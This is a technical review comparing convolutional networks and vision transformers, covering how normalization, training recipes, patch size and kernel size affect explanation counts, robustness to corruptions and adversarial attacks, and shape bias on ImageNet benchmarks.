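| Swin-T | 81.2 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| Smaller windows | 81.1 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 4,276 |
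| Smaller windows, batch normalization | 80.6 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 943 |
| Smaller windows, group normalization | 81.1 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 7,039 |

Using smaller filters or windows removed about 40% of the sub-explanations in each network. Replacing layer normalization with batch normalization then removed 78% of the rest in each network and lowered accuracy by half a point. This brought ConvNeXt close to the modern ResNets, even though its filters, blocks and stages were the same as in the layer-normalized version.

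Explanation size cannot easily account for the drop in ConvNeXt. The versions with layer and batch normalization have the same average number of explanations and almost the same average explanation size, but one has more than four times as many sub-explanations as the other. Size may matter more for group normalization, because its explanations contain more patches and so have more possible subsets. This could account for much of its lead over layer normalization.

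Jiang and colleagues changed normalization only in the versions with smaller filters or windows, so batch normalization might have a different effect with full-size ones. They also didn't train a ResNet-50 with layer or group normalization. If normalization is the main cause, using either one should make a ResNet much more compositional.

### What each layer normalizes

All three methods subtract a mean μ and divide by a standard deviation. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) gives the common formula:

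output = γ · (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here γ and β are learned, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The methods differ in which values share a mean and variance.

| Method | Values that share a mean and variance |
|---|---|
| Batch normalization | One channel, at all positions in all images of the batch |
| Layer normalization, as in ConvNeXt and Swin | All channels, at one position in one image |
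| Group normalization | A group of channels, at all positions in one image |

Jiang and colleagues point out that only batch normalization normalizes each channel separately. In the other two, a large activation raises the shared variance, which shrinks the other channels' outputs along with its own. They suggest that batch normalization lets a few large activations dominate the prediction, so hiding the patches that drive those channels would sharply reduce confidence.

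As evidence, they recorded each channel's largest activation in the last block for every image, then ranked the channels by their average across images. The strongest channels stood out much more with batch normalization, in both ConvNeXt and Swin. This supports their account but does not establish it, because they didn't suppress the dominant channels and recount the sub-explanations.

Alternatively, the layers may respond differently to a partly blurred image. After training, batch normalization normally uses stored averages, while the other methods compute new ones for each image. If four channels at one position have activations of 8, 2, 1 and 1, layer normalization turns them into about 1.7, −0.3, −0.7 and −0.7, before γ and β are applied. If blurring halves all four activations, these normalized values stay the same, whereas batch normalization with stored averages would pass on the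 weaker signal. Layer and group normalization could therefore preserve confidence even if no channel dominated.

Other evidence on batch normalization doesn't decide between these explanations. In *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025) compared networks trained with and without it and found consistent differences in how their representations cluster, but they did not compare it with layer or group normalization.

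### Cross-testing

Two networks can be equally compositional and still use different parts of an image. Jiang and colleagues tested this by finding the important pixels for one network and showing them to another. A method called iGOS++ produced a heatmap for the first network. Starting from a blurred image, they revealed the pixels in order of importance and averaged the second network's confidence s over the whole process. To compare networks with different confidence levels, they rescaled the result:

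score = (s − b)/(t − b)

Here t is the second network's average confidence on full images and b is its average confidence on fully blurred ones. With t = 0.8, b = 0.1 and s = 0.66, the score is 0.8.

When they plotted the networks by similarity, the ConvNeXt variants stayed together after the change of normalization, and so did the Swin variants among the other undistilled transformers. The individual scores need some care, because heatmaps from the batch-normalized Swin give nearly every network a high score. A fairer check takes the layer- and batch-normalized versions of the reduced ConvNeXt and Swin and pairs them in all three possible ways. Each network then supplies one heatmap and receives one in every pairing. Calculated from the published scores, the averages are:

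| What the paired networks share | Average cross-testing score |
|---|---|
| Family (ConvNeXt or Swin) | 0.82 |
| Normalization | 0.79 |
| Neither | 0.78 |

Sharing a family affects cross-testing scores more than sharing a normalization method does, which fits the clusters. Which features a network uses seems to depend on its family, while its tolerance for missing patches follows normalization much more closely. But the differences in score are small, and scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 among Swin networks that differed only in their random seed.

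ConvNeXt formed its own cluster, separate from the ResNets, and the older and newer ResNets also separated, so "family" here does not mean convolution as opposed to attention. Scores between clusters also depended on which network's heatmaps were used. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.82 with VGG19's heatmaps, but VGG19 scored only 0.65 with ConvNeXt-T's. Jiang and colleagues infer that older CNNs use fewer features, which are probably a subset of those in newer networks.

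Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) also find, in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, that networks with the same kind of normalization can use different pixels. They searched for small image regions that preserve a network's output. The regions for ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, which both use layer normalization, correlated at only 0.27 to 0.33, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 when the search was repeated on the same network. The repeats changed only the search's random seed. Without separately trained copies of each network, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from architecture, and the published weights may not have shared a training recipe.

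In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) instead found a large ConvNeXt V2 closer to a ViT than to ResNet-152. The overlap of its minimal pixel sets, measured as twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, was 0.30 with the ViT and 0.16 with the ResNet. The networks differed in size and pretraining data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of normalization or any other part of the architecture. It does show that convolution alone doesn't make two networks use the same pixels.

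### Masking, confidence and random seeds

The number of sub-explanations depends strongly on what replaces the hidden patches. Jiang and colleagues repeated the measurement for four networks, replacing the hidden patches with plain grey instead of blur and again counting sets that keep at least 50% of full confidence.

| Network | Blur | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 297 | 234 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 5,360 | 769 |
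| Swin-T | 7,268 | 1,374 |
| LeViT-256, a distilled transformer | 254 | 235 |

Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T still have the most sub-explanations when grey replaces blur, but ConvNeXt-T has only about 3 times as many as ResNet50, down from 18 times. The switch removes more than 80% of the sub-explanations for ConvNeXt and Swin, a reduction at least as large as the one batch normalization caused. The batch- and group-normalized networks were not among the four tested with grey, so the main result was tested only with blur.

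Masking can also mislead a network, as well as remove information. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) found that blacking out patches pushed ResNet-50 towards unrelated classes such as "crossword puzzle", as though the mask were evidence. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples. A low count of sub-explanations may therefore partly reflect errors caused by unnatural images. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing, its predictions became much more stable under masking. Training the normalization variants the same way would help separate these errors from dependence on the missing parts.

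A further difficulty is that networks can have different counts simply because one produces more confident probabilities. For example, if a two-class network scores the correct class 4 above the other on the full image and 1 above it on a partial one, the probabilities of the correct class are 98% and 73%, so the partial image keeps 74% of full confidence. Doubling all the network's scores changes none of its decisions but raises this share to 88%. If the partial image had favoured the wrong class by 1, doubling would have lowered the share from 27% to 12%.

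The batch-normalized variants have unusual confidence levels. With their own heatmaps, they score 1.24 (ConvNeXt) and 1.11 (Swin), so they are on average more confident about partly revealed images than about full ones. Calibrating all the networks so that their confidence matches their accuracy would make the comparison fairer, but Jiang and colleagues report no such test.

Kelly and colleagues object to the 90% confidence threshold because a set of patches can meet it even when the network now ranks another class first. For example, if a network gives its chosen class 30% on the full image, patches that give it 27% count as an explanation. They instead require the network to keep its original prediction, and they search for pixels rather than fixed patches. They did not count sub-explanations this way, so their method hasn't yet been used to test the effect of normalization. *Generating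 Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) still uses the older definition with its 90% threshold, but replaces the grid with irregular image regions.

Variation between random seeds is unlikely to explain the whole effect of batch normalization. Over three training runs, Swin-T averaged 6,349 sub-explanations with a standard deviation of 488, and DeiT-S averaged 3,731 with a standard deviation of 1,257. Batch normalization lowered the count by 2,417 in ConvNeXt and by 3,333 in Swin, which is the same proportional drop. But Jiang and colleagues report only one run of each normalization variant, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Nobody seems to have published a replication with more seeds or with a training recipe developed for batch normalization.

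## ResNet-50 and DeiT-S trained with the same recipe

A network's behaviour on altered or unusual images is indirect evidence of the features it has learned. For example, a network that stays accurate when an image's texture changes probably doesn't rely much on texture. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) used such images to compare ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, and gave ResNet-50 the transformer's training recipe one element at a time. One large gap between the networks disappeared and another remained. They attributed the second to self-attention, but later experiments suggest that much of it comes from other design components, especially large patches.

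### How the networks were matched

DeiT-S has about 22 million parameters and ResNet-50 about 25 million. Bai and colleagues trained both on ImageNet-1K for 100 epochs, the usual length for a ResNet but a third of the usual length for DeiT. They also left out three of DeiT's regularizers, which might have been too strong for such short training. ResNet-50 reached 76.9% accuracy and DeiT-S 76.8%.

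At this point the two networks matched in size, data, training length and accuracy, but the rest of their training recipes differed. ResNet-50 used SGD with momentum, a learning rate that fell in steps, and no strong augmentation. DeiT-S used AdamW, a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve, and three augmentations: RandAugment (random distortions), Mixup (blending two whole images) and CutMix.

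### Texture patches

A texture patch attack pastes small pieces of texture onto an image to make a network misclassify it. With four patches covering at most 10% of the image, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. Bai and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 with DeiT's augmentations.

| Network | Augmentation | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None of the three | 76.9 | 19.7 |
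| ResNet-50 | RandAugment | 77.5 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix and RandAugment | 76.7 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | All three | 76.4 | 48.6 |
| DeiT-S | All three | 76.8 | 47.7 |

With the same three augmentations, the networks are almost equal, so augmentation can account for the 28-point gap. CutMix alone closes it. This makes sense, because CutMix trains a network on images that contain a piece of another image. The ResNet-50 trained with CutMix and RandAugment also beat DeiT-S when the attack used ten patches, by 34.5% to 28.9%.

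In adversarial training, a network learns from images with tiny changes designed to mislead it. Under this training, replacing ReLU with GELU closed a second gap between the models, raising ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 32.3% to 40.3%, the same as DeiT-S's. Bai and colleagues count the activation function as part of the transformer's recipe, but it is part of the network's design.

### Difficult photographs, corruptions and changed textures

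The other tests used three sets of images. ImageNet-A contains real photographs that are hard to classify, ImageNet-C applies 75 corruptions such as noise and blur, and Stylized-ImageNet replaces an image's textures while preserving its overall shapes. ImageNet-C scores are errors, so lower is better.

| Network and recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
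| ResNet-50, own recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT's recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

ResNet-50 did best when trained with its usual SGD optimizer plus the cosine schedule, RandAugment and Mixup from the transformer's recipe. Switching to AdamW, the transformer's optimizer, made ResNet-50 slightly worse on every test.

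The next table divides DeiT-S's original lead into the part that a new recipe for ResNet-50 removes and the part that remains.

| Points | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lead | 9.0 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| Removed by DeiT's recipe | 1.3 | 2.3 | −0.1 |
| Removed by the best recipe | 3.1 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Left after the best recipe | 5.9 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

Bai and colleagues call the effects of training choices on these tests "subtle". That is fair for DeiT's recipe, but the best recipe for ResNet-50 removes about a third of DeiT-S's lead on ImageNet-A and more than half on the other two tests. They tried only a few combinations of augmentations, so a wider search might have removed more. But they chose the best recipe by its scores on these same tests and ran no comparable search for DeiT-S, and both choices favour ResNet-50.

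The best augmentations depend on the test. CutMix with RandAugment gave ResNet-50 its best score against texture patches but its worst on Stylized-ImageNet. ResNet-50 scored 7.1% on Stylized-ImageNet with these augmentations, compared with 8.4% under the same optimizer and schedule without augmentation. A network can learn to ignore pasted textures and still depend heavily on the texture of the object itself.

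### The missing combination

Bai and colleagues report results on these tests for only three of the four combinations of architecture and recipe, omitting DeiT-S trained with ResNet-50's recipe. They note that DeiT-S overfits and loses considerable accuracy without strong augmentation.

| ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | ResNet's recipe | DeiT's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| DeiT-S | x | 12.2 |

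DeiT-S leads by 7.7 points with its own recipe and would lead by x − 3.2 points with ResNet's. The interaction is the difference between these leads, 10.9 − x, which is zero only if x is 10.9. If x were 5.0, DeiT-S would lead by 1.8 points with ResNet's recipe, and the other 5.9 points of its 7.7-point lead would depend on combining the transformer with its own recipe.

Bai and colleagues did train the missing combination in their adversarial experiments. With ResNet's recipe, DeiT-S's accuracy under attack fell from 40.3% to 31.9%, compared with 32.3% for ResNet-50 with ReLU and 40.3% with GELU. When they applied parts of DeiT's recipe to ResNet-50, AdamW made adversarial training collapse, and the augmentations made it very unstable. The recipe's effect therefore depends strongly on the architecture in adversarial training, though it may depend less on it in ordinary training.

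ViTs can still have an advantage without strong augmentation if something else prevents them from settling in sharp minima. When Chen and colleagues trained both families with basic augmentation and the SAM optimizer, ViT-S/16 beat ResNet-50 by 1.4 points on ImageNet and by 6.5 on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. The larger ViT-B/16 beat ResNet-152 by 4.4 points on ImageNet-C, but by only 0.7 on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic and other renditions of familiar objects. Strong augmentation is therefore unlikely to cause the whole gap on corrupted images, although SAM also changes the recipe.

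Wightman and colleagues trained both ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with each of two recipes. Testing these models on the three image sets would show how much the remaining gap depends on the recipe, although neither recipe is the plain one that Bai and colleagues used for ResNet-50.

### The shortened recipe

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object that cutting DeiT's training to 100 epochs and removing some of its regularization handicaps it. They prefer to compare each network at its best. A handicap to DeiT-S would matter most to the causal question if it had created the gap, but the 300-epoch results of Bai and colleagues, who trained every network with DeiT's standard recipe, suggest that it did not.

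| Network, 300 epochs | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 8.8 | 50.3 | 9.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.2 | 17.6 | 45.8 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-200 | 82.1 | 23.8 | 40.8 | 13.6 |
| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 19.2 | 42.8 | 15.1 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 27.9 | 38.0 | 17.9 |

With DeiT's recipe, DeiT-S's lead over ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A grows from 7.7 points at 100 epochs to 10.4 at 300. Its lead on Stylized-ImageNet grows from 4.8 to 5.6 points, and its lead on ImageNet-C stays about the same. The short recipe therefore made DeiT-S's lead smaller on two of the three benchmarks and didn't cause it.

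However, at 300 epochs DeiT-S is 1.8 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images. Bai and colleagues therefore compared it with ResNet-101, which has about the same accuracy but twice as many parameters. DeiT-S's lead then shrinks to 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, 3.0 on ImageNet-C and 3.2 on Stylized-ImageNet. Making a ResNet deeper, without changing its token mixer, closes 85% of the gap on ImageNet-A but only 43% on Stylized-ImageNet. DeiT-B keeps a clearer lead over ResNet-200, so size doesn't fully explain the transformers' lead.

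ImageNet-A is also a questionable test for comparing the two families. Pinto and colleagues point out that its images were selected because ResNets did badly on them, which makes any comparison with another architecture unfair. Scores also depend heavily on preprocessing. When Pinto and colleagues switched from the standard preprocessing to the settings recommended for each model, without changing any weights, a BiT version of ResNet-50 rose from 11.0% to 26.9% and overtook ViT-B/16, which fell from 24.2% to 23.3%.

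### Evidence for attention

Bai and colleagues had two further reasons for crediting the transformer's architecture. The first came from distillation experiments, in which they used DeiT's recipe to train ResNet-50 as the student with DeiT-S as the teacher, and then reversed the roles.

| Network | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
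| ResNet-50, taught by DeiT-S | 5.2 | 54.2 | 9.8 |
| DeiT-S, taught by ResNet-50 | 10.9 | 49.3 | 11.9 |
| DeiT-S | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

Each student moved slightly towards its teacher but stayed much closer to the undistilled version of itself. This is good evidence that architecture causes the remaining gap. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that a DeiT-S taught by a CNN lost most of its sub-explanations. Distillation can evidently change how a network responds to missing patches without making it much less robust to corruptions.

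The second reason came from a hybrid network, which passes the output of part of a ResNet-18 to a small DeiT. Trained with DeiT's recipe, the hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet. Its lead was about a seventh of DeiT-S's on ImageNet-A and about half of DeiT-S's on Stylized-ImageNet.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of attention, because DeiT-S also differs from ResNet-50 in its normalization, activation function, patches and constant resolution. Bai and colleagues refer to "self-attention-like architectures", which could include all of these differences. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) still uses the narrower reading, attributing the advantage to "the self-attention architecture itself".

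Attention alone doesn't prevent a network from relying on misleading features. Pinto and colleagues fine-tuned 13 networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, either of which was enough to identify the class. They then randomized either the digit or the photograph in the test images. Every network kept at least 95% accuracy when the photograph was randomized, but fell to about 50%, or chance, when the digit was randomized. Transformers and CNNs had all learned the digit, which was the easier feature, and largely ignored the photograph. ConvNeXts also depended slightly less on backgrounds than ViTs and Swins did. These networks had different published recipes, so the results can't measure the effect of attention.

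### Making a ResNet robust without attention

Two of the researchers behind the 2021 comparison later helped challenge its conclusion in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022). The team added parts of the transformer's design, but not attention, to a ResNet. They trained all their DeiT-S-sized networks with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe and kept computation roughly constant.

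They first switched to depthwise convolution and widened the network. This nearly matched DeiT-S's accuracy on ordinary images but left the network much less robust. They then enlarged the patches to 16 × 16 pixels, enlarged the filters from 3 × 3 to 11 × 11, and kept only one activation and one normalization layer in each block. The table covers ResNet-DW, one of their four versions.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R |
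|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 9.9 | 51.2 | 39.2 |
| ResNet-DW | 79.7 | 10.6 | 50.1 | 41.3 |
| With 16 × 16 patches | 78.5 | 17.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| With 11 × 11 filters as well | 79.0 | 18.8 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| With fewer activations and normalizations as well | 79.4 | 18.6 | 42.3 | 45.9 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 |

All four versions of the finished CNN are at least as robust as DeiT-S on all three tests. Over three training runs, their Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet-C scores had standard deviations of at most 0.6 points, so the improvement over the starting networks is far too large to be due to chance. The lead over DeiT-S on ImageNet-C is less certain, because it is only half a point for the version in the table.

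Patches make the largest difference. They remove 5.8 of the 7.3 points separating ResNet-DW from DeiT-S on ImageNet-C and more than close the gap on Stylized-ImageNet. But the gain depends on patch size, since patches of 4 × 4 pixels, the size ConvNeXt uses, raised the Stylized-ImageNet score by only 0.8 points and slightly increased the ImageNet-C error.

Large patches also change the network's hierarchy. To keep the final grid at 7 × 7, Wang and colleagues removed some of the later reductions in resolution. With 16 × 16 patches, the first three stages all work on a 14 × 14 grid, as a ViT does, instead of on grids of 56 × 56, 28 × 28 and 14 × 14. The benefit could therefore come from separate patches, an early drop in resolution, or both.

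Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the patches with four overlapping 3 × 3 convolutions that each halve the resolution, giving the same sixteenfold reduction without separate patches. ResNet-DW then scored 16.2% on Stylized-ImageNet, nearly as much as with patches, but its ImageNet-C error was 48.4, much closer to the original 50.1 than to the 44.3 with patches. The other three versions followed the same pattern. The early drop in resolution seems to explain most of the gain on changed textures, while resistance to corruptions depends more on cutting the image into separate patches.

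Results for the Swin transformer are consistent with this. Swin-T uses attention, but its patches are 4 × 4 and it lowers its resolution in stages. Its ImageNet-C error is 48.4, closer to ResNet-50's 51.2 than to DeiT-S's 42.8. ConvNeXt-T, which has a similar design to Swin-T but no attention, scores 41.6. (Liu and colleagues report higher errors even for larger versions of both networks, apparently on a different scale.) Attention is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a low error on this test.

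Wang and colleagues also repeated the distillation experiment with their new ResNets and found them more robust than their teacher, DeiT-S. The new ResNets' robustness comes from their design, since distillation changed most scores by less than a point. ResNet-50's failure to learn DeiT-S's robustness from its predictions therefore does not reflect a general limitation of convolution.

The new ResNets did not catch up with DeiT-S on ImageNet-A. They scored 11.8% to 14.0%, compared with 7.0% for ResNet-50 and 19.9% for DeiT-S. Enlarging the images from 224 to 320 pixels raised their scores to between 19.0% and 22.3%, and DeiT-S's to 23.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that objects in ImageNet-A are unusually small. If so, image scale accounts for part of the gap, but DeiT-S is ahead at both sizes.

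These experiments show that a CNN can match DeiT-S on most of the tests, but they do not show that attention contributes nothing to DeiT-S. The CNNs also had an advantage, because Wang and colleagues chose where to place their activation and normalization layers by comparing results on the robustness tests, and did not adjust DeiT-S in the same way. A more direct test would replace attention in DeiT-S with convolution and leave everything else unchanged. The isotropic ConvNeXt comes close to this, but Wang and colleagues did not include it.

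### Attacks not used in training

Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, tested how well adversarial training protects networks against kinds of attack not used in training. Their tests included the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S from the 2021 comparison. Under the attack used in training, which can change every pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S had similar accuracy (36.7% and 35.6%). Under an attack that instead limits the overall length of the change, DeiT-S was 40.1% accurate and ResNet-50 only 15.6%. The parity that Bai and colleagues found under adversarial training doesn't extend to every attack.

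Croce and Hein also trained a standard ResNet-50 with GELU, a modified ResNet-50 with a patchify stem and depthwise convolution, and a ConvNeXt-T. The next table compares them with the 2021 DeiT-S. An attack's L2 limit is the maximum length of its change to the image, and its L1 limit is the maximum sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values.

| Accuracy under attack (%) | Training attack | L2 limit | L1 limit | At most 100 pixels |
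|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Modified ResNet-50 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.2 | 30.6 | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| DeiT-S | 35.6 | 40.1 | 21.7 | 24.5 |

With the modifications, ResNet-50 is well ahead of DeiT-S under the attack used in training. The modifications close 72% of the gap between the two models under the L2 attack, but only a little over 40% under the other two attacks.

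To find out which modifications mattered, Croce and Hein retraced the steps from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt with much shorter adversarial training of 16 epochs.

| Network | Training attack | L2 limit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| With GELU | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| With patchify stem | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| With both | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| With both and depthwise convolution | 35.0 | 38.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.9 | 29.5 |

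Patches more than double accuracy under the L2 attack but make little difference under the training attack. Under the training attack, GELU alone adds 1.5 points, too small a gain to be meaningful with 1,000 test images, but it adds 6.0 points when the network also has patches. The two components therefore interact, so testing either one alone would miss much of its effect.

Croce and Hein conjecture that patches help because each one involves few input values. For a change x to d values, the two kinds of limit are related by

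‖x‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖x‖∞

where ‖x‖∞ is the largest single change and ‖x‖₂ is the length. For a whole color image of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so a limit on the largest change says little about the length. For a 4 × 4 patch it is about 7. Protection against one kind of attack might then carry over to the other more easily. They did not test this explanation separately.

The transformers' remaining advantage under the L1 and 100-pixel attacks might come from attention or from patch size. The stem that Croce and Hein borrowed from ConvNeXt uses 4 × 4 patches, whereas DeiT-S uses 16 × 16. XCiT, another transformer in their comparison, scores 22.2% and 20.8% on these two attacks, close to DeiT-S. It computes attention between channels instead of between positions, and uses depthwise convolutions to help information move between patches. The advantage therefore probably doesn't require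 ordinary self-attention between patches, though XCiT was also trained with a different, carefully tuned recipe.

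## Shape and texture: augmentation, kernel size and pretraining data

The cue-conflict test uses images whose shape and texture suggest different classes, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin, and records which class a network predicts. Most other robustness tests measure accuracy on damaged images. Early reports found that CNNs tend to predict "elephant" and that ViTs lean more towards "cat". This difference doesn't by itself show that architecture is the cause, because a CNN's choice depends heavily on its training. The best-known experiment on kernel size also changed the length of training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the kernels.

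### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues introduced the test in 2019. They used neural style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,200 images whose shape and texture belong to different categories. The 16 categories include cat, car and airplane. The network's answer is the category whose ImageNet classes have the highest total probability. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained a ResNet-50 that named the shape in 11.7% of the images and the texture in 48.4%, so its shape bias is 11.7/(11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. The other 39.9% of its answers matched neither cue.

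A network's shape bias can therefore rise without the network recognizing more shapes, if it recognizes fewer textures. This happened when Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect how far an image had been rotated, instead of what it showed, and then fitted a classifier to its features. Shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% after ordinary training. Shape answers rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%, while texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8%.

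Geirhos and colleagues found that people recognize objects mostly by shape, while CNNs trained on ImageNet rely mostly on texture. In 2021, Tuli and colleagues reported that ViTs rely more on overall shape than CNNs do. A common explanation is that attention can relate distant parts of an outline in a single step.

The test images may favour the texture answer. Hermann and colleagues point out that style transfer, which was used to make the images, relies on the features of a CNN trained on ImageNet, so the images are not independent of the networks under test. When Geirhos and colleagues asked people to name the texture, people were right only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. The textures may be easier to recognize for a CNN than for a person, and perhaps than for a ViT.

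### Augmentation and cropping

Standard ImageNet training uses random crops that cover 8% to 100% of the image. A small crop of an animal photo may contain plenty of fur but little of the animal's outline, so Hermann and colleagues suspected that random cropping leads networks to use texture. Training on central crops instead raised shape bias by 4.6 to 9.3 points in all four CNNs they tried.

They then added further changes to ResNet-50's training one after another. All figures in the table are percentages.

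| Change, added to those above | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| Color distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
| Noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| Augmenting 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
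| 270 epochs instead of 90 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

Shape answers more than tripled, so this network did learn to recognize more of the shapes. Its architecture did not change, so a ResNet-50 can classify images by shape most of the time with its usual small filters, though this one lost 5.5 points of ordinary accuracy.

The effects of the augmentations partly overlap, although Hermann and colleagues describe them as additive. Color distortion, blur and noise raised shape bias by 6.3, 5.7 and 11.2 points when used alone, a total of 23.2, but by only 16.6 points when used together. Noise also had a larger effect on networks trained on central crops, where it added 17.0 points. The effect of each change therefore depends on what else is in the recipe, as it does in the steps from ResNet to ConvNeXt.

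The training objective mattered less than the augmentations. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to represent two distorted versions of an image alike, gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% from ordinary training with labels. But when Hermann and colleagues trained with labels and SimCLR's augmentations, shape bias was 40.4%. SimCLR's advantage over ordinary training therefore came from its augmentations, perhaps helped by its longer training.

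Among CNNs trained with the same objective, AlexNet (2012) had a shape bias 8 to 16 points higher than ResNet-50. This difference between architectures is at least as large as the effect of color distortion or blur alone. Augmentation has a much larger effect only when several changes are combined.

None of these networks was a ViT, so it is unknown whether the same augmentations would move a ViT by as much.

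### Attention inside a ResNet

Hermann and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 that used self-attention in place of convolution, with each position attending to a 7 × 7 window around it. With the same hyperparameters, the attention version had a shape bias of 20.2% and the convolutional version 23.2%. This comparison tests the token mixer unusually directly because the rest of the network stayed close to an ordinary ResNet. It provides no evidence that computing mixing weights from the image makes a network rely on shape, but it doesn't rule out an effect of global attention, since the attention here was local.

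A network that prefers texture can still represent shape. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes to identify either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images. Probes on the last convolutional features of a ResNet-50 identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9%. Probes on AlexNet's identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%, even though AlexNet itself usually classifies these images by texture.

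Shape became harder to decode after global average pooling in ResNet-50 and in the fully connected layers that follow the convolutions in AlexNet. Part of the preference for texture therefore seems to arise when a network turns its features into a prediction. ViTs with a class token handle that step differently, which could partly explain a gap in shape bias between a ViT and a ResNet.

### RepLKNet and its 31 × 31 kernels

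A convolution can also combine information from distant parts of an image in one step if its filter, or kernel, is large enough. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, built RepLKNet, a CNN with the same overall layout as the Swin transformer but with depthwise convolutions in place of attention. The kernels in its four stages are 31, 29, 27 and 13 positions wide. On ImageNet-1K, RepLKNet-31B and Swin-B both reach 83.5% accuracy with 224-pixel images.

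RepLKNet-31B had a much higher shape bias than Swin-B. RepLKNet-3, the same design with 3 × 3 kernels throughout, had a shape bias very close to that of ResNet-152. Ding and colleagues infer that shape bias depends on the effective receptive field and not on the query-key computation in attention. They argue this would also explain why ViTs, which attend globally, have a high shape bias, and why Swin, which attends within windows, has a low one when trained on ImageNet-1K.

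Their result is good evidence that a network can have a high shape bias without attention. The claim about receptive fields is weaker, because they didn't measure the receptive field of most of the networks involved. For the others, they found the smallest central square containing half of the pixels' contributions to the middle of the last layer, and reported its share of the image area.

| Network | Square's share of the image (%) | Shape bias tested |
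|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 3.2 | No |
| ResNet-152 | 3.9 | Yes |
| RepLKNet-13 | 30.2 | No |
| RepLKNet-31 | 43.2 | Yes |
| RepLKNet-3 | Not measured | Yes |
| Swin-B | Not measured | Yes |

Only ResNet-152 and RepLKNet-31 have both measurements, and these two differ in much more than kernel size. RepLKNet-3 very likely has a small receptive field. Luo and colleagues' formula implies that, at equal depth, a stack of 31 × 31 kernels has a receptive field about 11 times as wide as a stack of 3 × 3 kernels (√(960/8)). Swin-B's receptive field is much harder to guess, because its windows shift from layer to layer and its resolution falls in stages.

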